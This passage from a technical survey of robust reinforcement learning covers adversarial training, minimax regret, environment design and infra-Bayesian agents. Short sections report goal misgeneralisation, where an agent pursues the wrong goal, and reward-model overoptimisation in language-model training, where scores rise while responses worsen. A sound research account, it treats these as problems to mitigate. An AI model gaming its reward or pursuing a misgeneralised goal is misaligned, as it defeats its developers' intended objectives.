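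For example, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a half-cheetah policy with friction randomised between 0.1 and 0.9 times the usual value, then tested it over the same range. It scored 3,864 on average, compared with 5,659 for a policy trained without randomisation. The randomisation had made the policy good at low friction but worse at every other level. When the researchers changed the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation produced the most robust policy.

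OpenAI's robot hand is a well-documented success for domain randomisation outside simulation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block to requested orientations, randomising friction, masses and many other properties. On the physical hand, the policy reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before failing, compared with 0 for a policy trained without randomisation. The successful policy also had a memory, so it could adjust to the hand it was controlling, much as an agent with memory could learn which of two doors was good.

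That policy maximised an average. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, also vary the simulator, but use the worst case. Their agent acts in a nominal simulator. For each step it learns from, the program works out where the same action would have led in each of three simulators, and uses the lowest of the three resulting values. Suppose the immediate reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the three next states are worth 10, 8 and 3. The agent then learns that the action is worth

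1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7,

as in the robust Bellman equation. A less cautious "soft-robust" version takes the average of the three, which gives 7.3.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the agents on nine tasks, using versions the agents had not trained on, such as balancing a longer pole. The robust agent beat the ordinary one in all nine, and the soft-robust agent did so in eight. In two tasks that the researchers examined more closely, tripling the ordinary agent's training episodes did not help it, and domain randomisation over the same three simulators did significantly worse than the robust method.

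The choice of simulators still mattered. In one task, the agent trained to swing up pendulums 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres long and was tested on pendulums 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 metres long. Performance improved as the researchers moved the longest training length closer to the test lengths. The uncertainty set is also rectangular, so the agent prepares for a pendulum that changes length mid-swing.

### A pessimistic model from fixed data

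Model exploitation is a particular risk where a fixed dataset has few records. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, deal with this by making the learned model itself the adversary:

1. Fit a neural-network model to the recorded transitions.
2. Start from recorded states and use the model to generate short sequences of two or five steps. Train the policy on these together with the real data.
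3. Adjust the model to minimise λ × (the policy's value in the model) − (the average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The log-likelihood term keeps the model accurate where there are data. In regions without data, nothing counteracts the first term, so the model's predictions become pessimistic and the policy learns to avoid those regions. The weight λ is small (0.0003 in the experiments) so that the model still fits the data well.

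Earlier theoretical work gives two guarantees for the exact version of this problem. With high probability, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's true value, and the policy does about as well as any policy that the dataset covers. The second guarantee assumes realizability, and RAMBO's alternating updates only approximate the worst case.

On 12 datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial updates and 773 for the best earlier method. However, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each dataset and reported the one that did best in the actual environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do. When they chose the settings from the training process alone, the total was 786.

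Pessimism did not always help. On some datasets, the best of the three settings was λ = 0, which removes the pessimism. On six datasets from a four-legged robot in a maze, RAMBO scored 67 in total, while a method that does not learn a model scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained with learned models may be too aggressive and run into walls.

### Why two-player training can fail

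When both networks are learning, each faces a changing opponent, so the process may cycle or collapse instead of settling. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that RARL can be unstable even in simple linear control problems, and they compare several attempts to fix this in *UACER*. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) strengthens the adversary in stages, while QARL controls how rationally it acts. Their own method, UACER, averages several estimates of each action's value to reduce noise. It also adds a bonus where the estimates disagree. The bonus encourages exploration early on and shrinks as training continues.

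After training, Wu and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows the average return over five runs.

| Method | Swinging up a pole | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| CAT | 0 | 229 | 10 | 193 |
| QARL | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
| UACER | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |

In these runs, CAT did worse than RARL on every task, and QARL was about as good as RARL overall. UACER did better on all four tasks, although its lead on the cheetah was small. The pole task gives a reward only for success, and CAT's policies received no reward in any run. RARL's results on the pole task varied so much between runs that the average is not very informative.

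The adversary's strength is also hard to set. If it is too weak, the agent can earn a high reward in training without becoming robust. If it is too strong, it can prevent the agent from ever succeeding, and the agent has nothing useful to learn from. (Training on the environments where the agent's regret is highest, instead of those where its reward is lowest, is one way to avoid impossible tasks.)

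Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, regulate the adversary through its objective. It maximises the ratio

total cost to the controller / total squared force.

Doubling every force multiplies the denominator by four, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. This discourages it from pushing as hard as it can. The controller still minimises its ordinary cost.

### Inside and outside the training range

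Lee and Lee tested how robust a controller remains outside its training conditions. They trained it to balance a two-link pendulum on a cart while an adversary pushed the upper link with a force of at most 5. They then replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force and compared the results with those of six other training methods, using 20 training runs for each method.

| Constant force | Average cost with the ratio method | Lowest average cost with any other method | Episodes in which the ratio method's pendulum fell |
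|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | 8% |
| 6 (outside the training range) | 7.29 | 8.01 | 78% |

At a force of 4, the five methods in the main comparison, which included RARL and domain randomisation, let the pendulum fall in 54% to 100% of episodes. At 6, above the training limit of 5, the ratio method had lost most of its advantage. Leaving the training range may not explain the whole decline, because a larger force is also harder to resist. The test is milder than a true worst case because a constant force does not respond to the controller, so an adversary that stayed within the limit might do more damage than these figures suggest.

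The learned adversary provided a benefit that random forces did not. Among the alternatives to the ratio method, training with random forces gave the best results at forces of 0 and 2, but its cost at a force of 2 was still about four times the ratio method's.

Some of the robustness carried over to a kind of change that was not part of training. Lee and Lee varied the masses of the two links, which training had kept fixed, and the ratio method had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations they tried. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where the ratio method's cost was 6.17 and the best method's was 1.65.

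On an easier task with a single pendulum, the ratio method did worse than ordinary training when there was no disturbance, with a cost of 1.91 compared with 0.61. Two methods in which the adversary interferes with the controller's own commands had much higher costs, at 4.24 and 8.17. Under a force of 6, well beyond this task's training limit of 2.5, RARL and ordinary training had almost the same cost (28.5 and 28.8), and the ratio method was worse than both at 34.1.

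### Tests with other kinds of disturbance

Many papers test a method only against the kind of disturbance it was designed for. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks in which researchers can disturb the agent's observations, actions, rewards or environment. The disturbances can be present throughout training or only during testing.

PPO, a standard learning algorithm, lost reward quickly on the half-cheetah when Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its observations or actions. It lost more when the noise appeared only during testing. A method designed for robustness to changing dynamics also did significantly worse when gravity and wind kept changing, or when the lengths of the robot's torso and foot did.

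In another task, a robot arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together. A method designed to handle misleading correlations maintained a steadier reward than one that trained the agent against a learned adversary. Gu and colleagues also used a language model as an adversary. It received a description of the task and the current state and reward, then chose false observations for the agent. These observations reduced PPO's reward more than random noise from the same range did.

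In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) test filtering a trained agent's observations before it acts on them, an alternative to adversarial training that takes less computation. They ran 115,200 episodes with 192 combinations of agent, attack and filter. The attacks make small changes to the observations that are calculated to mislead the policy. The next table shows results for one attack on two agents that use the same learning algorithm. Scores are averaged over several attack strengths, and a score of 1 means the agent does as well as it would with no attack and no filter.

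| Filter | Landing a spacecraft | Driving on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last three observations | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Rounding of observations | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Replacement of suspicious observations | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Averaging recovered part of the lander's loss but nearly halved the driver's score, which the attack alone had not reduced. Replacing suspicious observations was much worse than the attack in both tasks. Mohan and colleagues conclude that a defence needs testing in normal conditions as well as under attack. Their attacks are based only on the agent's policy, not the filter, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do better.

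### New adversaries in the game of Go

The best Go programs learn by playing against themselves, which is a form of adversarial training, but at least one of them still loses reliably to an adversary trained against it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze that program, KataGo, and trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo lost even though the rules of Go are fixed and fully known, so a program's model of the game has no errors.

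Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by leading it into positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a large circular group of stones and does not detect the danger until the group can no longer be saved. Human experts learned the technique and beat KataGo with it, without help from a computer.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one:

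| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions constructed to illustrate the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, so testing only those attacks would have made them look successful. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same circular pattern. Even with a perfect model of the rules and many examples of a specific weakness, the programs had learned to resist particular versions of the attack but not the pattern in general.

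## Should the agent guard against the worst outcome or the worst regret?

Robust planning and adversarial training both evaluate a policy by its worst case. The main objection is that this makes agents too cautious. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) note that maximin policies can do badly in most of the scenarios the designer considers possible. Rectangular uncertainty sets make agents even more cautious, as in the drone example.

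### Two rules that disagree

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions and considers two models possible.

| Action | Reward under model A | Reward under model B | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Risky | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Regret here compares an action with the best action for the same model, not with the maximin value that infra-Bayesian regret bounds use. A maximin agent takes the safe action, which avoids a possible loss of 0.1 but may miss a gain of 9 under model B. A Bayesian agent would choose the safe action only if it gave model B a probability below 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%.

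The minimax regret rule chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret, which is the risky one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) credits maximin to Wald and minimax regret to Savage.

The two rules also lead to different choices for the tigers. The largest regret from running the anti-poaching programme is 1.59, which occurs if the yearly extinction risk is 8%, and the largest from doing nothing is 0.65, which occurs if the risk is 20%. A planner who minimises the largest regret therefore does nothing, while the robust planner runs the programme.

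Minimax regret also does not guarantee a minimum reward. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 5 and the risky one gives either 0 or 11. The largest possible regret is 6 for the safe action and 5 for the risky one, so the agent takes the risky action and may receive 0. If a reward of 0 would mean bankruptcy, and the designer has not penalized bankruptcy enough, maximin is the better rule.

### Problems with minimax regret

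An option that the agent does not take can change its choice between the others. Add a third action to the first example, which pays 12 under model A and −5 under model B:

| Action | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Risky | 11.1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| New | 0 | 15 | 15 |

If the agent must commit to one action, it now switches from the risky action to the safe one. This cannot happen under maximin, because an action's worst reward does not depend on which other actions are available. A defender of minimax regret could reply that the new action changes how much reward the agent could miss. Even so, a designer may not want an agent's behaviour to depend on options it rejects.

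Regret is also harder to compute, because it compares a whole policy with the best policy for the same model. For a single model, Rigter and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for problems in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost:

regret(s) = Σ π(a|s) [gap(s, a) + E regret(s′)].

The gap is how much worse it is to take action a once and then follow the best policy than to follow the best policy from the start. Suppose the delivery robot counts steps without discounting and p is 0.2. The ramp takes 3 steps. Waiting once and then taking the ramp if the lift fails takes 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 steps on average, so the gap is 0.4. The regret R of always waiting satisfies R = 0.4 + 0.8R, so R = 2. This matches the direct calculation, since always waiting takes 5 steps on average, 2 more than the ramp.

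With a set of models, the gap in one state depends on the best policy for the whole model, and therefore on transitions in other states. According to Rigter and colleagues, value iteration based on their equation still finds the exact minimax regret policy if the uncertainties for different states and actions are independent. When the uncertainties are linked, exact optimisation is intractable. Treating them as independent allows parts of different models to be combined, which exaggerates the regret. As a compromise, the researchers allow the model to change only once every n steps. A larger n captures more of the links but takes more computation.

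### Between the average and the worst case

A percentile criterion also reduces caution, but without using regret. It needs a probability distribution over models, and maximises the reward that the policy reaches with, say, 95% probability. In the first example, if model B has a probability of 97%, the risky action earns 10 with more than 95% probability, so the agent takes it. If model B has a probability of 90%, the risky action reaches only 0.9 with 95% probability, so the agent takes the safe action. The criterion ignores how bad the remaining 5% of cases are, so at 97% the agent would take the risky action even if it lost 1,000 under model A.

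A soft-robust criterion gives weight to the other models as well as the worst one. Mankowitz and colleagues' version averages over all of them. A designer can also average over only the worst share of the models, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). If models A and B are equally likely, the worst 50% consists of model A alone, and the risky action scores 0.9. The worst 60% includes some of model B, and the score rises to (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 10)/0.6 ≈ 2.4. The agent then takes the risky action.

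Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply one risk measure to randomness within a model and another to uncertainty about the model. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. Two distributions are equally likely. The poorest 5% earn 4,000 in one and 10,000 in the other, and everyone else earns more than 10,000. If the policymaker merges the two distributions, the poorest 5% earn 7,000 on average, which hides the chance that they earn only 4,000. If the policymaker keeps the distributions separate and looks at the worse half of the possibilities, the figure is 4,000.

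In robust satisficing, the agent looks for the policy that still reaches a target value under the largest model error. Suppose the delivery robot's nominal p is 0.5. If its target is 0.8, it takes the ramp, which is worth 0.81 whatever p is. If the target is 0.85, the ramp always falls short, while waiting succeeds as long as p is at least 0.36, so the robot waits. The designer chooses a target instead of the size of an uncertainty set, and that choice matters just as much. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) applies the idea to bandits and defines regret relative to a satisfactory standard.

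### Caution that fades as data arrive

In a Bayesian-risk MDP, the agent's caution depends on how much it has learned. The agent keeps a posterior over the unknown parameters of its model. At each step, it works out the expected cost of an action under each possible parameter value, then applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the results. Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, write the Bellman equation as

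V(s, μ) = min over a of ρ_μ( E_θ[cost + γV(s′, μ′)] ),

where μ is the posterior, θ is a parameter value drawn from it, ρ is the risk measure and μ′ is the posterior after the next observation. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter and the optimal value approaches that of the true MDP. The equation is hard to solve because the agent needs a value for every possible posterior. Lin and Zhou solve it for a finite set of posteriors, add more where needed, and calculate upper and lower bounds on the exact answer.

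*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a quantile as the risk measure. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a uniform prior over p, finds that 40% of its waits succeed, and plans with the 10% quantile, the value that p has a 10% chance of falling below.

| Waits so far | 10% quantile of p | Value of waiting at that p | Choice (the ramp is worth 0.81) |
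|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.76 | Ramp |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.84 | Lift |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.86 | Lift |

The effect of the quantile on the value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

But a robot that cautiously takes the ramp after ten waits gets no more data about the lift. If p is really 0.4, waiting is worth 0.87, but the robot will never find out. Song and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a low quantile and raises it gradually during learning, especially for actions that the agent has rarely tried. At the 90% quantile, the robot would plan with p = 0.60 and try the lift again.

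The algorithm divides learning into periods of random length. At the start of each, it updates the posterior and the quantiles and computes a new policy. Song and colleagues prove that, averaged over the prior, total regret after T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. This holds whether regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment or against the best robust value. In their experiments, the algorithm performed well in one environment that requires sustained exploration and another that heavily penalizes exploratory mistakes.

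These results address uncertainty caused by limited data, and they assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. If the robot's model has no state for "out of order", the posterior still narrows as data arrive, so the robot becomes less cautious even though its model is wrong. Song and colleagues also distinguish their problem from safe exploration, where some actions are dangerous in the true environment. An agent that delays exploration can still enter a state it cannot leave.

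### Training where regret is highest

Regret can also guide the choice of training environments. In unsupervised environment design, the designer leaves some features open, such as wall positions in a maze, and an algorithm sets them during training. A reward-minimising adversary can wall off the goal, but that maze has zero regret because no policy could do better. Regret is high when the agent fails in a solvable maze.

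Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for each maze, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues approximate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist (the agent that the designer wants to use), an antagonist and an adversary that builds the environments:

1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
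3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The protagonist learns to reduce this regret, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to increase it.

If finishing quickly earns a bonus, the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. The tasks therefore become harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the adversary jointly do the best they can against the protagonist, but they do not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

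The researchers tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither. On a simulated hopping robot, the reward-minimising adversary drove the agent's reward to zero once the researchers stopped limiting its strength, while PAIRED kept the task solvable.

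Minimax regret can also stop an agent from learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two kinds of maze. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at one end of the crossbar, but the agent cannot see which, so it can only guess. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the agent averages 0 and has a regret of 1. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns 0.9, so even an agent that always fails has a regret of only 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where there is nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

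Beukman and colleagues solve this in stages. They fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, minimise the largest regret over the remaining mazes, and repeat until they have covered all of them. Each stage keeps the original bound on regret and cannot increase the largest regret over the remaining mazes.

### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can be competent in a new environment and still pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

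Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%, and the largest possible reward is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so maximising average reward does little to correct it. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the mouse usually fails. An adversary that looks for high regret would choose the rare mazes and expose the mistake.

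Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this argument. If at most a fraction ε of the training mazes can reveal the wrong goal, a policy can come within ε of the best average reward in training and still pursue the wrong goal after deployment. Any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum, however, earns within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, provided that the agent can see the whole maze, training can include every maze the agent will meet, and the reward is correct in all of them.

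The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training, so the mouse could learn to value them for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%.

Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal unless this share was about 10% in the corner and key tasks, or 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when the share was 1%. The best results came from combining ACCEL, which stores high-regret mazes and randomly edits them, with exact regret values from a program that solved each maze. This combination was highly robust in all three tasks, even at the smallest share.

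Regret can rarely be calculated exactly. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation on the key task when it estimated the best possible reward in a maze from the highest reward the agent had earned there. In the revealing mazes, chests were rare and the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance, so the regret estimates were too low. Regret-based methods also failed when training contained no revealing mazes and the edits could not create any.

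Training against the worst-case reward did not help in either of the two tasks where the researchers tried it, and the agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes. In the corner task, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes.

### When the reward model is wrong

The proof about goals assumes a correct reward, which developers of language models do not have. They often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. As training continues, the score can keep rising even as the responses get worse.

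Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the true reward as unknown but close to the learned one. For each prompt, the true rewards of the possible responses can differ from the learned ones by up to δ in total. The agent can then either maximise the worst-case reward or minimise the worst-case regret.

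Let r_i be the learned reward of response i and π_i its probability. To lower the expected reward, nature does best to take δ from the most probable response, so the worst-case value is

Σ π_i r_i − δ × max π_i.

The penalty depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, but not on which responses receive them. To increase regret, nature instead adds δ to a response that the model does not give often enough. The worst-case regret is

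δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i.

A response with a low learned reward adds little to the regret, so the model has less reason to give it. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0:

| δ | Probabilities that maximise worst-case value | Probabilities that minimise worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 6 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 56%, 39%, 6% |

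The worst-case value method gives equal probability to every response it uses, so it ignores their ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret method earns at least as much true reward if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly.

They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and scored its responses with a held-out reward model, which agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs of responses. They compared their method with PPO and with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table shows the highest average improvement over the initial model, across five runs.

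| Method | Peak held-out reward | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust regret optimisation | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case value also did worse than the four other methods in the main comparison, including ensembles of reward models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism. Judging from the formula, the penalty seems to hurt performance because it discards useful information about which response is better.

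The comparison does not show that regret alone produced the winning result. The worst-case method used a fixed δ, while the winning method increased δ as the language model moved away from its starting point. The winning method also spread its correction over several responses. A simpler regret method, which gave the whole correction to one response, peaked at 1.17, below both PPO and GRPO.

The held-out scores came from another reward model, so they do not show that people would prefer the responses. The researchers also used that model to label training data for the first reward model and to tune their method. A developer without such a model would not know when the reward had peaked. When Wang and colleagues used a better training reward model, which agreed with the held-out one on 95.2% of pairs, the methods differed much less.

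## How do infra-Bayesian agents relate to robust reinforcement learning?

The designer of a robust agent has to supply the set of models. Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent consider many such sets and learn which fit the world. Planning is almost the same as in a robust MDP, but learning is quite different.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which half follow a simple pattern. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give this pattern probability 1. In some, the odd bits are random, and in others they follow rules that no computer could calculate. The hypothesis is true if any of these distributions is correct, so the agent doesn't have to predict the odd bits.

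A Bayesian could put a prior on the same set, but averaging over the prior gives a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. Kosoy argues that an agent with limited computing power can only use distributions that are easy to compute. If it is a Bayesian, it is therefore certain that the world is easy to compute, which is false. Solomonoff induction can learn half a pattern despite this, but no computer can run it exactly. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, aim for good behaviour under a weaker assumption: that the world has some easily computed properties. (Diffractor is Appel's pen name.)

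An agent that acts also needs hypotheses about how the world responds. In this theory, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy π and an environment μ together determine a distribution over complete histories, written μ^π. A set E of environments generates a law (in full, a crisp causal law), which maps each policy to a credal set:

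Λ(π) = closed convex hull of { μ^π : μ in E }.

Taking the convex hull adds every mixture of the distributions, and closing it adds the limits of those mixtures. A policy's value under the law is its worst-case expected reward over Λ(π).

For the delivery robot that knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the law maps "take the ramp" to a single distribution, because the ramp never fails. It maps "always wait" to a set of distributions, in which the chance of delivery on the first step ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. As before, the worst-case values are 0.81 for the ramp and 0.714 for waiting.

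Different sets of environments can generate the same law. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers and a lamp then turns red or green. The lamp always turns red in one environment and always turns green in another. Adding a third environment, in which the left lever gives red and the right lever gives green, does not change the law for an agent that does not randomise, because both colours were already possible whichever lever it pulled. For this reason, Diffractor and Vanessa treat the map from policies to sets as more fundamental than the set of environments.

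The theory usually assumes that agents do not randomise by themselves. Tossing a coin is treated as an action, and the law also covers how the coin behaves. In the example with two doors, exactly one of which is good on each visit, an agent with a fair coin could guarantee a value of 2.37. If the coin might land heads with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and nature can exploit the bias, the guaranteed chance of a reward on each visit drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and the guaranteed value to 1.89.

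### Where the two theories coincide

In a supra-MDP, as in the tiger problem, each state-action pair has its own credal set of next-state distributions, so a supra-MDP is a state-action rectangular robust MDP.

Nature, which infra-Bayesian writers often call Murphy, can choose a different member of the set at every step, and its choice can depend on the whole history. Each way of making these choices is an environment, and together these environments generate a law.

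An infra-Bayesian agent plans backwards from the last step, using the same calculation as robust value iteration. In the tiger example, this produces the same table of rounds.

Both theories also guarantee a stationary optimal policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits this result for robust MDPs to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui. The infra-Bayesian proof starts with any optimal policy. Switching at some step to the policy that is best from the current state cannot raise the worst-case loss, and repeating the switch eventually produces a stationary policy.

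One apparent difference is that nature in a robust MDP often has to choose one model and keep to it. According to *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), Iyengar called this the static model and the version in which nature can choose again at every visit the dynamic model. As with the tigers, the best guaranteed value is the same in both under state-action rectangularity. A key step in Grand-Clément's proof is that when the agent's policy is stationary, a dynamic nature faces an ordinary MDP whose states are the agent's state-action pairs. That MDP has a stationary solution, so nature gains nothing by varying its choice.

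Memory can help an agent even when it doesn't improve the guarantee. If either door could be bad regardless of the other, no policy guarantees more than 0, so always going left is as good as any other policy under the maximin rule. But if the same door happens to be good on every visit, an agent that remembers which door gave a reward will do better than one that always picks the bad door. An infra-Bayesian agent can include "the same door is always good" as another law and try to benefit from it.

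### Hidden states

A supra-POMDP extends a supra-MDP to states the agent cannot see. It adds a rule for what the agent observes in each state and a credal set for the initial state.

Suppose the lift either works all day and always comes at once, or is out of order all day. The robot knows only that the lift works on at least half of all days. If its model lacks this hidden state, the robot still takes the ramp, which is worth 0.81. In a supra-POMDP, nature chooses the probability that the lift works today, which must be at least 0.5, and the lift then stays working or broken all day. Waiting once and then taking the ramp if the lift doesn't come now guarantees about 0.86, so the robot tries the lift first.

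Every supra-POMDP generates a law, since each way that nature can choose the states and transitions gives an environment. A law can also be converted into a supra-POMDP, in which each hidden state consists of an environment that the law allows and the history so far. Nature chooses the environment at the start, and that environment's probabilities then determine the observations. This supra-POMDP generates the original law. It can have infinitely many states, so the construction is not in itself a practical way to plan.

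Some laws do not come from any supra-MDP. For the drone that flies east and back in a steady wind, a supra-MDP would let the wind change direction between flights and guarantee only a 9% chance of success. A law can keep the wind steady and guarantee 21%.

The robust POMDP is robust reinforcement learning's version of this model. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that, once states are hidden, the optimal value can depend on whether nature chooses once (static) or again at every step (dynamic). It can also depend on whether the agent or nature moves first. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade causes an unknown but fixed drift, while wind causes a drift that changes. A designer using a supra-POMDP could include the blade's condition in the hidden state, so that nature chooses it only once, and let nature choose the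 wind at every step.

### Merging states

Credal sets can also make a large model smaller. Suppose a machine can be sound, worn or broken. In each period without servicing, it breaks with probability 0.1 if sound and 0.3 if worn. An agent can merge "sound" and "worn" into a single state, "running", with a probability of breaking in the interval [0.1, 0.3].

In general, the agent collects the next-state distributions of all the states it has merged, replaces each next state with its merged version, and takes the closed convex hull of the results. The interval contains intermediate values such as 0.2 because an agent that sees only "running" may not know the machine's condition. If the history makes sound and worn equally likely, the chance of breaking is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

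Given any history, the true chance of breaking is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.3, so it lies in the interval. It may change from one period to the next as the machine wears, and a supra-MDP allows such changes. The full machine therefore behaves in one of the ways that the small model allows, so any bound on the worst-case loss in the small model also holds for the full machine. For the bound to hold, the loss must depend only on the merged state, or the small model must use the highest loss among the states it merges.

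Suppose each period after a breakdown costs 1 and γ is 0.9. A sound machine has a 0.2 chance of becoming worn in each period without servicing. Servicing costs 0.4 a period, prevents further wear and reduces the chance of breaking to 0.05, whether the machine is sound or worn.

| Policy | Worst-case loss in the small model | True loss if the machine starts sound | True loss if it starts worn |
|---|---|---|---|
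| Never service | 7.30 | 5.98 | 7.30 |
| Always service | 5.86 | 5.86 | 5.86 |
| Service only when worn | Not available | 5.28 | 5.86 |

With the small model, the agent services the machine in every period, and the guarantee of 5.86 is correct. But if the machine starts sound, this policy costs 0.58 more than the best policy for the full model. Merging very different states would be worse. If the machine never broke in one state and always broke in the other, the interval for the probability of a breakdown would be [0, 1], and the agent would learn nothing from it.

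A law can be true even though the agent has no exact model of the world. For example, a robot does not need to represent all 2^300 settings of a building's doors, lights and switches if it has a few merged states and intervals wide enough to cover the effects of those settings. The agent still has to find such intervals, and it cannot calculate them without the full model.

### Learning which laws are true

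Appel and Kosoy contrast their approach with most work on learning in robust MDPs, which assumes that each uncertainty set is a ball and that the training data come from its centre, usually a simulator. Their agent learns directly from the world, or from a simulator too complex for it to model exactly. They mention one earlier study in which the agent also learns from the robust MDP itself, but each uncertainty set is either a single distribution or a set the agent already knows.

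The data then depend on nature's choices, which can depend on the agent's past behaviour. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is an AI system that manages a share portfolio while other traders study its past trades and try to profit from them. Another is a self-driving car whose sensors cover only the nearby area. The chance that something new enters this area can vary between days and places in complicated ways.

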